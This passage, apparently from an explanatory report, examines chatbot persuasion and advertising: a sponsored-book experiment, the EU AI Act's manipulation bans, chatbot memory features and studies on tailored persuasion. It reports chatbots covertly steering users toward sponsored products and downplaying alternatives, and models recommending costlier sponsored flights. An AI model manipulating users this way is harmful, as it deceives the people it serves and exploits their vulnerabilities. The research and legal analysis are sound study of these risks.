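| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

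Each participant was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, and the detection score is the average across participants. Most people noticed no bias, so they scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but they were usually right about which books it had promoted.

Switching from search to chat made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. The instruction to persuade added another 34.4 points. The resulting 61.2% suggests what a company might gain by no longer separating adverts from answers. It does not estimate the effect of ChatGPT's present adverts, which are more like the neutral placement. Hiding the persuasion cut the share who chose a sponsored book by a third, but that share was still about twice the level expected by chance.

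Labels helped surprisingly little. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and even with labels on the screen, most people didn't identify the promoted books as favoured. The researchers suspect that participants saw the labels but didn't take them as a reason to doubt the chatbot's comparison. Labelling one of five books doesn't show readers that the chatbot has described the other four unenthusiastically, whereas a label on a banner marks the part of the page to discount.

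The models largely worked this way. They added caveats to the unsponsored books and described them flatly, and conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. So were conversations with more descriptions that related the sponsored book to the particular reader. But the models chose these tactics themselves as each conversation developed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of tailoring or of any other tactic.

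The researchers also ran a test close to the one in which people learn about a hidden commission and decide again. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking $1 instead, both before and after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Roughly 35% had kept their book at first, so the 5-point fall is a net loss of about one in seven of them, and most stood by their choice.

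Both results should be read cautiously, because the participants didn't care much about the books. In every group, more than 60% preferred a dollar to a book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Steering people between things they hardly want is presumably easier than changing a decision that matters to them. The chatbot's search tool also picked each sponsored book from the five closest matches to a request, so a reader who was steered still got roughly what they had asked for.

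Other evidence suggests that models will also promote worse deals. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. The test measured only what the models recommended, and travellers might still have refused. In the paper's own experiments, a short request for a comparison table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But users have to think of asking for one, and they may have no reason to.

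Companies may also have little incentive to make promotions obvious. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Tang and others in which people often overlooked personalised adverts inside chatbot replies. When the researchers disclosed the adverts, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The most directly relevant law is the European Union's AI Act. Article 5 bans some practices outright, and two of its clauses, 5(1)(a) and 5(1)(b), concern manipulation. They have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, are the main guide to what the clauses mean. They recommend reading the clauses narrowly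 because the fines are so high. They are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

Clause (a) applies to companies that sell AI systems and to organisations that use them. Its three demanding conditions must all hold, with a plausible causal link between them.

The first is a prohibited technique, which can be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission's reading covers a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, but not incidental behaviour that the provider took proper steps to prevent. It also covers influence that people are aware of but can't resist, whereas some philosophers think manipulation must be hidden. One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages using someone's personal data,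 or exploits their individual vulnerabilities, to the point of significant harm.

The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means substantially reducing someone's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Ordinary persuasion is lawful. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, interprets the guidelines as permitting emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate.

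Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the Commission also insists that the effect on each individual be significant. A chatbot that cost each of a million people €10 would therefore probably fall outside the ban, although cheap personalised selling is well suited to causing small losses to many people.

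Clause (b) has similar conditions on distortion and harm, but it covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, rather than systems that use a manipulative technique. The Forum repeats two of the Commission's examples: an AI toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that aims adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes.

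### Applying it to Dana

Suppose Dana's chatbot uses the fear version of the message in its answer because the course provider has paid for enrolments and the chatbot has recorded that she is terrified of failing. The technique probably qualifies, since the chatbot selected facts to exploit a known psychological weakness.

Distortion is harder to prove. Every fact in the message is true, so the company would call it lawful persuasion. An authority could answer that accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, a principle the EU's Court of Justice has accepted in consumer law. The authority would also want evidence that Dana would otherwise have decided differently. Comparing how equally anxious users responded to the fear and plain versions would help, but probably only the company has the records.

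The outcome would probably depend on the harm to Dana. Clause (a) plausibly applies if she borrows €9,000 that she can't repay, but it doesn't apply if the course costs €60 and is reasonably good, however cynical the message was.

Clause (b) covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, so it wouldn't protect her if the chatbot exploited only her fear of failure. It might apply if her anxiety were severe enough to count as a disability, or if she were unemployed and in debt and the chatbot exploited that. OpenAI's rule against adverts near mental health topics might not protect her either, because a conversation about retraining may not look like one about mental health.

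### Weaknesses particular to one person

Tegan Cohen saw this problem in the 2021 draft of the Act. The draft banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups defined by age or disability, but treated everyone else as able to protect themselves. A system that learns from individuals can find weaknesses that no list of groups would cover, such as being easy to influence only when tired or only on one subject. According to a Facebook document leaked in 2017, the company could tell when young users felt stressed or insecure, although Facebook denied targeting adverts by emotional state.

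Cohen also objects to legal standards based on an average person, because they are designed to ignore the individual quirks that such a system exploits.

The European Parliament's 2023 version of clause (b), reproduced in *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, 2024), covered a person's "known or predicted personality traits". That wording would have closely fitted a chatbot that uses a personality profile of its user, but the final list of vulnerabilities leaves personality out.

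The enacted law still answers much of Cohen's criticism. Clause (a) now covers manipulative techniques as well as subliminal ones, and the Forum reads it as including the exploitation of vulnerabilities that clause (b) doesn't list. The European Commission still starts from the average member of the targeted group. But if that is unworkable, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised, its guidelines let authorities consider what the system could do to a specific individual. Dana's fear could then count even though most people don't share it.

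This is only an option for the authorities, and a court might not accept it. An individual standard could also be unfair to companies, as Cohen recognises, if it made them liable for lapses they had nothing to do with. A user who buys a course at 3 a.m. because she is exhausted has not necessarily been manipulated. A sensible limit would be to hold a company responsible when its system detected or caused the weakness. That may be unusually easy to prove with chatbots, because the transcript often includes the user's own description of the weakness.

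### What consumer law adds, and who enforces the rules

Consumer law covers some of the cases that fall short of significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they otherwise wouldn't. An authority needn't prove significant harm, so the directive could cover even the €60 course. It also treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading if the omission is likely to affect the decision, so it fits the undisclosed commission better than Article 5 does. Its weakness is again that it judges a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who might have dismissed the message that frightened Dana.

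Neither consumer law nor the AI Act deals well with gradual changes in how a person thinks. Consumer law concerns transactions. The AI Act requires a distorted decision and significant harm, but someone who slowly stops trusting their own judgement may not have made any particular decision that an authority could examine. The Commission's closest example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, but the potential harm in that example includes suicidal behaviour.

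Member states were supposed to designate enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025, but a European Commission review from 2026 found that they were still doing so. The first expansion of Article 5, in July 2026, added bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, but no new rule on manipulation. Anyone can complain to an authority about a suspected breach, though Dana would first have to suspect one, and she can't compare what the chatbot tells her with what it tells people who aren't afraid of failing.

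## How an AI system builds a picture of one user

The chatbot in Dana's case could pick facts to frighten her because it had a record of her fear of failing. A language model on its own keeps no such record. It calculates a probability for each possible next word from the words it has been given so far, and a new conversation starts without the words from earlier conversations. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) expresses the effect of personalisation in a formula. An ordinary model estimates P(next word | words so far), while a personalised one estimates P(next word | words so far, this user). The formula doesn't specify how the model receives information about the user, which can happen in several ways.

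| Source | What goes in | What the system stores | What reaches the model when it replies | What the user can see or delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated instructions | What the user writes about themselves and the answers they want | The same text | The text | All of it |
| Memory of past chats | Earlier conversations | Short notes or a running summary | Whatever seems relevant | The notes or summary, which may be incomplete |
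| Connected accounts | Emails, photos, searches, viewing history | The original items, plus anything repeated in chats | Extracts and summaries chosen for the question | Which accounts are connected; deletion takes several steps |
| Inferred traits | Anything the user writes | Often nothing separate | The writing itself, or a label such as "anxious" | Only labels that the system saves and displays |
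| Fine-tuning | One person's past choices | A modified model | Nothing extra, because the model itself differs | Nothing readable; deletion means discarding the modified model |
| Body signals | Readings such as heart rate | The readings or a label | A number, or a label such as "tense" | Depends on the device and app |

Every user can talk to the same model unless the system personalises by fine-tuning. Software adds text about the user to the conversation, and the model uses it much as it would use anything the user had just typed.

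Users' stated instructions are the most transparent source of information about them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions as direct guidance about what the chatbot should know and how it should respond. If Dana writes "Keep it short, I have two jobs", she knows the chatbot has this information because she wrote it.

### What chatbots remember

ChatGPT's original memory feature, from April 2024, saved short notes during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the company added a background process in April 2025 that compiles useful details from many past chats. A more capable version, which began to roll out in June 2026, also revises those details as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

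In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Das and colleagues studied the older notes. Eighty regular ChatGPT users obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them, which gave the researchers 2,050 notes. For 96% of these notes, the researchers found no request in the user's message to remember anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some requests. However, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.4%, for 7,051 memory updates.

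About 52% of the notes recorded something psychological, such as an emotion, a goal or a belief. For example, one recorded that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". The 52% is approximate because GPT-4o classified the notes, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a related task. The notes of 35% of participants included health information, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. Most of the notes (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had written.

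ChatGPT now shows users a summary of what it remembers, and sometimes lists the sources it drew on beneath an answer. OpenAI says either may be incomplete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes a topic less likely to come up but doesn't delete the original, and deleting a chat can leave behind a saved note made from it. To remove every trace of her fear, Dana would have to delete the note and the chat, then check the summary, her archived chats, her files and any connected apps. Even that may not always have worked. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that chatbots could sometimes bring back memories users had deleted.

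Claude's memory is easier to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics, which users can open, edit or delete one by one. By default it doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, and it never saves some details, such as immigration status. But it isn't clear that a fear of failing exams would count as sensitive, although it may be the most useful fact for someone who wants to manipulate Dana.

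### Emails, photos and search history

Connected accounts give a chatbot information that the user never typed into it. Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets its chatbot, Gemini, use a person's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), the main engineering problem is that one person's emails and photos can be many times larger than the million tokens (words or pieces of words) Gemini 3 can process at once. Software therefore has to find the relevant items and "pack" them into the prompt. If someone asks for restaurants near their hotel, for example, Gemini searches their recent emails for details of the trip and their past reservations for the food they like.

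The connections are off by default. Google doesn't train its models directly on the inbox or photo library, but it does train on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce those responses. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find it in whichever place remained.

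Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may infer that someone loves heavy metal from concert tickets they bought for their brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner they have since divorced. It may also plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee. A manipulative appeal based on errors like these would probably fail and might well make the user suspicious.

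### Inferences, personal models and body signals

A system can also infer things that nobody told it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a tool that inferred a person's identity, personality, interests, routines, relationships and goals from up to 100 of their recent ChatGPT conversations, using at most four of their messages from each. A chatbot needn't save such inferences to use them. If Dana's messages sound anxious, the model may adapt to her anxiety without leaving a record of it that she could find or delete.

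Fine-tuning is further training, in this case on one person's choices. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody could discover that the person fears failure by reading those numbers. The memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude supply the model with text instead of fine-tuning it. Companies do train on some users' chats, but to improve a model that everybody uses.

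A watch or fitness band could supply body signals such as heart rate, which Dana can't control the way she controls what she types. In an experiment reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a language model adapted its persuasion to people's physiological signals without telling them.

### Three different predictions

Having information about someone is not the same as knowing how to influence them. Three tasks are easily confused:

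- inferring traits, such as whether Dana is anxious;
- predicting choices, such as whether she will enrol on the bookkeeping course;
- predicting what will change a choice, such as whether she would enrol if she heard about Friday's deadline but not otherwise.

Only the last directly helps a manipulator. For example, if someone has voted for the same party for forty years, their vote is easy to predict but hard to change.

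Let Y(m) be 1 if Dana enrols after reading message m, and 0 if she doesn't. A system can predict her choice by estimating Y(m) for the message she receives, but to tell whether the fear message works better on her than the plain one, it must estimate Y(fear) − Y(plain). Nobody can observe that difference directly, because once she has read one message, it is too late to see how she would have responded to the other alone.

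### How well can models infer traits?

Psychologists often describe personality using the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a language model estimated people's scores from a guided conversation. Its estimates correlated with the results of a standard questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait. Earlier studies that used Facebook posts and other existing text mostly found correlations of 0.25 to 0.40.

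If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.38 means that the model and the questionnaire place someone on the same side of the average about 62% of the time. A correlation of 0.58 raises this to about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. This level of accuracy is useful for sorting a million people into rough groups, but unreliable for judging any one of them.

The higher correlations also came from a conversation in which the model could ask follow-up questions about personality, whereas people mostly ask ordinary chatbots for things like recipes and spreadsheet help. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) notes that earlier evaluations relied largely on synthetic text or labels from crowd workers. Accuracy on months of everyday chats could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

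### Predicting choices

A "digital twin" is a model meant to answer questions as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project that built twins from interviews and tested them on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Each twin's score was its accuracy divided by the person's own consistency over two weeks. If Dana repeated 80% of her answers and her twin got 64% right, the twin would score 0.80. The interview-based twins scored 0.83, or 0.86 when they also had survey answers, compared with 0.74 for twins that had only demographic details. On economic games, which involve decisions instead of opinions, the project's twins scored 0.66.

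A digital twin can get much of its score by predicting the most common answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used a harder test by checking whether twins could predict which people would give higher answers than others to the same question. Detailed personal information helped, but the correlation between the twins' answers and people's actual answers was only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. This test is more relevant to customised manipulation, because a system that can't tell people apart has no basis for treating them differently.

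In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Deng, Wang and colleagues tried to predict people's moral choices and then influence them. They asked 200 people 300 yes-or-no questions each, nearly all about everyday moral dilemmas. They trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on answers from 120 participants to make a group model. Then they fine-tuned a separate version for each person, using about 200 of that person's answers. The personal models predicted individuals' answers with 63.4% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for the group model.

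The researchers next took pairs of participants and selected dilemmas on which their personal models predicted opposite answers. The pairs disagreed on 43% of these, compared with 37% of the dilemmas selected by a model without fine-tuning. When they disagreed, they did so in the predicted direction 77% of the time, compared with 48% for the model without fine-tuning. Both predictions were therefore right in about a third of cases (0.43 × 0.77 ≈ 0.33).

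The experiment shows only prediction and selection, although the paper describes this as manipulating people's behaviour. No message argued for either answer, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone's answer to a given dilemma changed. Choosing a topic that two people are likely to disagree about doesn't change what either of them thinks about it. Selection could still do harm. A feed that showed two neighbours only the subjects that divide them might convince them that they have little in common. Showing that would require a different experiment that measured what the neighbours thought of each other before and after.

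### Predicting what will change someone's mind

In the closest test of the third task, Shen and colleagues asked four models to predict belief shifts from conversations, with and without a profile of demographics and personality scores. The table shows each model's results.

| Model | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.436 | 0.430 |
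| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 |

Only DeepSeek improved much with profiles, and it still did worse than GPT-4o did without them. These models are not the newest, and stronger ones might benefit more from profiles.

The predictions were also less precise than the correlations might suggest. GPT-4o's were off by an average of 14.3 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 16 points if it had predicted no change for every participant.

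A manipulator's task is even harder, because a manipulator has to choose a message before seeing the reply, while the models' predictions could draw on the participant's replies to the chatbot. The models also predicted only how far people moved in the conversation they had, not whether a different approach would have moved the same person further.

### Would a longer history help?

A chatbot may have years of conversations to draw on. Interviews predict people's choices better than demographics do, which suggests that richer information helps, but more text alone may not. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used people's answers to 500 questions to predict their answers to 88 others. Replacing the full record with a learned selection of relevant answers raised the accuracy of a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, from 57.3% to 62.3% in one wave of the survey and from 55.8%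 to 62.6% in another. A larger model might need less help, but finding the useful parts of a long history is evidently a problem in itself.

A record of what Dana has said is also different from a record of what has changed her mind. To learn what changes her mind, a system would have to try different approaches on her and track the results. Suppose she follows 60% of recommendations that mention a deadline and 40% of those that don't. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) would take roughly 95 recommendations of each kind. At two recommendations a week, that would take nearly two years, and Dana might change in that time.

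An operator wouldn't need to be so careful, because even a guess slightly better than chance can be profitable. It could also pool results from millions of users to learn what works on people like Dana, then adjust for what it knows about her.

Sometimes a manipulator does not need to infer a user's traits. A saved note of Dana's own words may be more useful than an estimate of her neuroticism with a correlation of 0.5.

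## Whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive

Even a perfectly accurate note about Dana helps a persuader only if it changes which message would work best on her. If the same message worked best on everybody, a company that knew nothing about its users could send it to them all and lose nothing. The gain from tailoring is therefore:

gain = (average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them) − (average effect of the best single message)

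Suppose a company can promote the bookkeeping course with a message about retakes (A) or one about salaries (B). Half of its customers are anxious and half are ambitious. The table shows how many points each message moves each group on a 100-point scale.

| | Anxious customers | Ambitious customers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

If everyone gets message A, the average effect is 3 points. If the company knows which group each customer belongs to, it can send A to anxious customers and B to ambitious ones, which raises the average to 3.5. Perfect tailoring therefore adds half a point, or about 17%.

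That gain soon disappears if the company has to guess which customers are anxious and which are ambitious. If its guesses are right 60% of the time, anxious customers move by 3.2 points on average (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2) and ambitious ones by 2.6 (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2). The overall average is 2.9, which is worse than sending everyone A. The company breaks even when it guesses right two thirds of the time. The personality estimates in the previous section put people on the correct side of the average 62% to 70% of the time, so using them here would produce anything from a small loss to a gain of 0.05 points.

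A company can avoid the loss by ignoring weak guesses. If it guesses that a customer is ambitious, and the guess is 60% likely to be right, message A still has the higher expected effect (2.8 points against 2.6). The company should therefore send A anyway, and it gains nothing from the guess.

Tailoring also doesn't help if people differ only in how persuadable they are. If message A moved anxious customers by 10 points and ambitious ones by 1, and message B did worse with both, the company would know whom to contact but would have no reason to vary the message. Language models can write a new message for each person, which should improve tailored messages, but they can also write a better single message for everyone. A fair experiment has to compare the model's tailored messages with its best single message.

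### Matching adverts to personality

Sandra Matz and colleagues made the best-known early case for tailoring in 2017. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes their field experiment with over 3.5 million people, in which they predicted Facebook users' personalities and showed them matching adverts. The matching affected what people bought, which is more impressive than a change in survey answers.

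Critics objected that Facebook's software had determined who saw each advert. Such software targets the users most likely to respond, so an advert written for extraverts may reach extraverts who were already about to buy. The advert would then sell more even if its wording made no difference. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* gives the same warning about advertising experiments in general. In the project that *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* describes, Meta's software apparently did not distribute the adverts at random.

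Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used surveys and adverts written by ChatGPT in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In one study, participants who saw an iPhone advert aimed at extraverts were willing to pay $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which could have been chance. This shows that the adverts suited some people better than others, but a plain, well-written advert might have appealed more to everybody.

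In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), people rated political adverts as slightly more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that this advantage remained even when people were warned about the targeting. Both studies relied on people's own judgement of what was persuasive.

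*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and had it write messages to them about political issues. The messages were persuasive, but including the details made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

### Where the 81% figure comes from

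The most widely quoted result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side to defend and an opponent, either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

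The table shows how each change of opponent affected the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with the other side. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts, against a human without them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without the facts, against a human without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
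| Human with the facts, against a human without them | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with the facts, against GPT-4 without them | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The famous 81% figure compares GPT-4 that had personal information with humans who had none, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Only the last row isolates what tailoring added to GPT-4. The original paper reported that difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error and gave P = 0.07, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The best estimate is still a sizeable gain, but the data are also consistent with no gain.

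An 81% rise in the odds is also smaller than it sounds. If 20% of people would otherwise have reached a given level of agreement, the odds are 1 to 4, and raising them by 81% would increase the share to about 31%.

It isn't clear how GPT-4 used the six facts. The researchers measured features of its style, such as emotional tone and analytical language, and found them much the same with and without the facts, though the arguments themselves may have differed. In every condition except GPT-4 with the facts, debating tended to harden people's views, so at least part of the apparent advantage was that views hardened less. The corrected paper still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Supporting that conclusion would require comparing the gain from tailoring for GPT-4 with the gain for humans, and neither gain was clearly different from zero.

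### Larger experiments

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, studied the effects of tailoring and conversation separately. In two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on teachers expressing their views in class. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to the traits and beliefs they had reported. Others had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued directly or asked questions that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds.

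All four approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation had a clear advantage, although the researchers had predicted that the generic message would do worst. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of 2 points, which rules out tailoring doubling a message's effect, but they could easily have missed a gain of half a point. The researchers had also checked that the arguments were similar in content across the four approaches, which made the comparison cleaner but may have left GPT-4 less room to find a better argument for each person.

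An experiment needs far more people to detect a gain of half a point. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. They tested three kinds of personalisation:

- adding the participant's starting opinion, and their explanation of it in their own words, to the model's instructions;
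- fine-tuning the model on conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political details;
- using a second model, with access to all of this information, to predict which of several possible replies would persuade the participant most.

Overall, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an average effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any study. With so many participants, we can be fairly confident that the gain was real but small.

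Other changes increased persuasiveness much more than personalisation did. Further training, known as post-training, increased it by up to 51%, and a better prompt by up to 27%. The best prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, was more persuasive than the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" by 2.29 points, about five times the gain from personalisation.

However, the most successful kind of post-training may itself have included some tailoring. The system generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a model trained to predict belief change picked the most promising one based on the conversation so far. On two open models, this added 2.32 points even without a profile. The small personalisation effect therefore measures only what a profile adds to a chatbot that can already respond to what people say, not the value of responding to them.

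### Donations, flood barriers and heart rates

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested tailoring with real money in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. They showed each participant six short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer charities. People or GPT-4.5 had written each post for a general audience, for someone who shared the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or for someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

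In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts tailored to someone else raised the least money, and posts tailored to the reader did not raise significantly more than generic posts. In the second, with 642 people, posts tailored to the reader received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts tailored to someone else.

The second result, an apparent gain of nearly a quarter, is weak evidence that tailoring by AI makes messages more persuasive. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI-written posts in both experiments and changed only the human writers, who in the second experiment wrote for people like themselves. Participants also rated the tailored and generic AI posts as almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). Because the money for all six posts came from the same ten cents, a more appealing post could receive more at the others'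 expense without increasing the total.

Tailoring backfired in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). The researchers told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for its risks. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same arguments with everybody, but it told some participants that it would explain them through their job, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies from that field. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot was neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

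The neutral chatbot without tailoring reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either the personal analogies or the warmth alone made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. With both, it was about as persuasive as the neutral version. These changes did not clearly affect decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget went on to reject it.

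One possible reason is that the analogies diluted the arguments. A nurse who hears flood sensors compared to patient monitors learns nothing more about whether the budget is too high. The chatbot tailored how it explained its arguments but not which arguments it chose, so we can learn little from the experiment about a system that finds the one consideration Dana cares about. The experiment does show that mentioning someone's background isn't automatically persuasive.

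The most striking positive result came from *Sensed but Not Told*, in which 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against opinions they had chosen, and in half of the conversations software gave it measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. With the measurements, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. People moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

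Before participants knew about the sensing, they also rated the sensing chatbot as 1.42 points more persuasive, again out of seven. After the researchers told them, the difference fell to 0.33 points. Participants were always told halfway through the session, so the order of the conversations could partly explain the fall.

The experiment can't establish that the body signals were responsible. Whenever the chatbot received them, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which could have been more persuasive regardless of the person's heart readings. Giving it someone else's readings with the same instructions would have helped to separate these explanations. The confidence interval for the extra movement also ran from 0.06 to 1.07 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

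### Why the results conflict

Kellogg Insight reports that Teeny, who worked with Matz on the 2024 adverts, sees a common theme in this research: individualised messages do better than generic ones. The pattern in the table seems less consistent.

| Study | People | Information used for tailoring | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 300 who debated GPT-4 | Six demographic facts | Odds of agreement up 48.7%, possibly by chance |
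| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | Traits and beliefs | No clear gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Views in people's own words, sometimes with demographics | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Caffier and colleagues | 1,300 | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | No clear gain in one experiment; 2.6% more of the bonus in the other |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Job, studies or hobbies | About 7 points out of 100 lost, unless the chatbot was also warm |
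| *Sensed but Not Told* | 24 | Heart rate and pupil size | 0.57 points on a seven-point scale |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from sample size. If changes in ratings vary as much as they did in the data from Shen and colleagues (an SD of about 22 points), detecting a gain of 0.43 points by the usual statistical standards would take about 41,000 people in each group. An experiment with 150 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. More precise measurements reduce these numbers, but a small study will still usually miss a small gain, and any significant gain it does find is probably an overestimate. The heart-rate result equals 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, more than twenty times the effect in the *Science* study. Chance and the extra instructions seem likelier to explain most of that gap than a real advantage of body signals over a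 person's stated opinions.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures, because people are poor judges of what persuades them. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with a chatbot that was either extraverted or introverted and argued for one side or the other. Participants rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their minds more when it disagreed with them. People who already agree have less room to move. Their high ratings may show only that they enjoyed hearing their own view. Matching the chatbot's personality to the participant's made no difference to how far opinions moved.

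Ratings give some indication of whether a message persuades. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. With a correlation of that size, people can still rate an advert highly without being persuaded by it. The early studies that favoured tailoring relied heavily on ratings, whereas the larger chatbot experiments measured changes of opinion.

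Some apparent successes also came from studies that had no untailored message for comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by Lin and others in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. When the researchers ran a fourth experiment with a group that received no personalisation, they found no significant difference. In a well-known study by Costello and others, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, but the chatbot personalised every conversation. We therefore can't tell from this study whether the chatbot needed to know exactly what each person believed or whether good counterarguments would have been enough.

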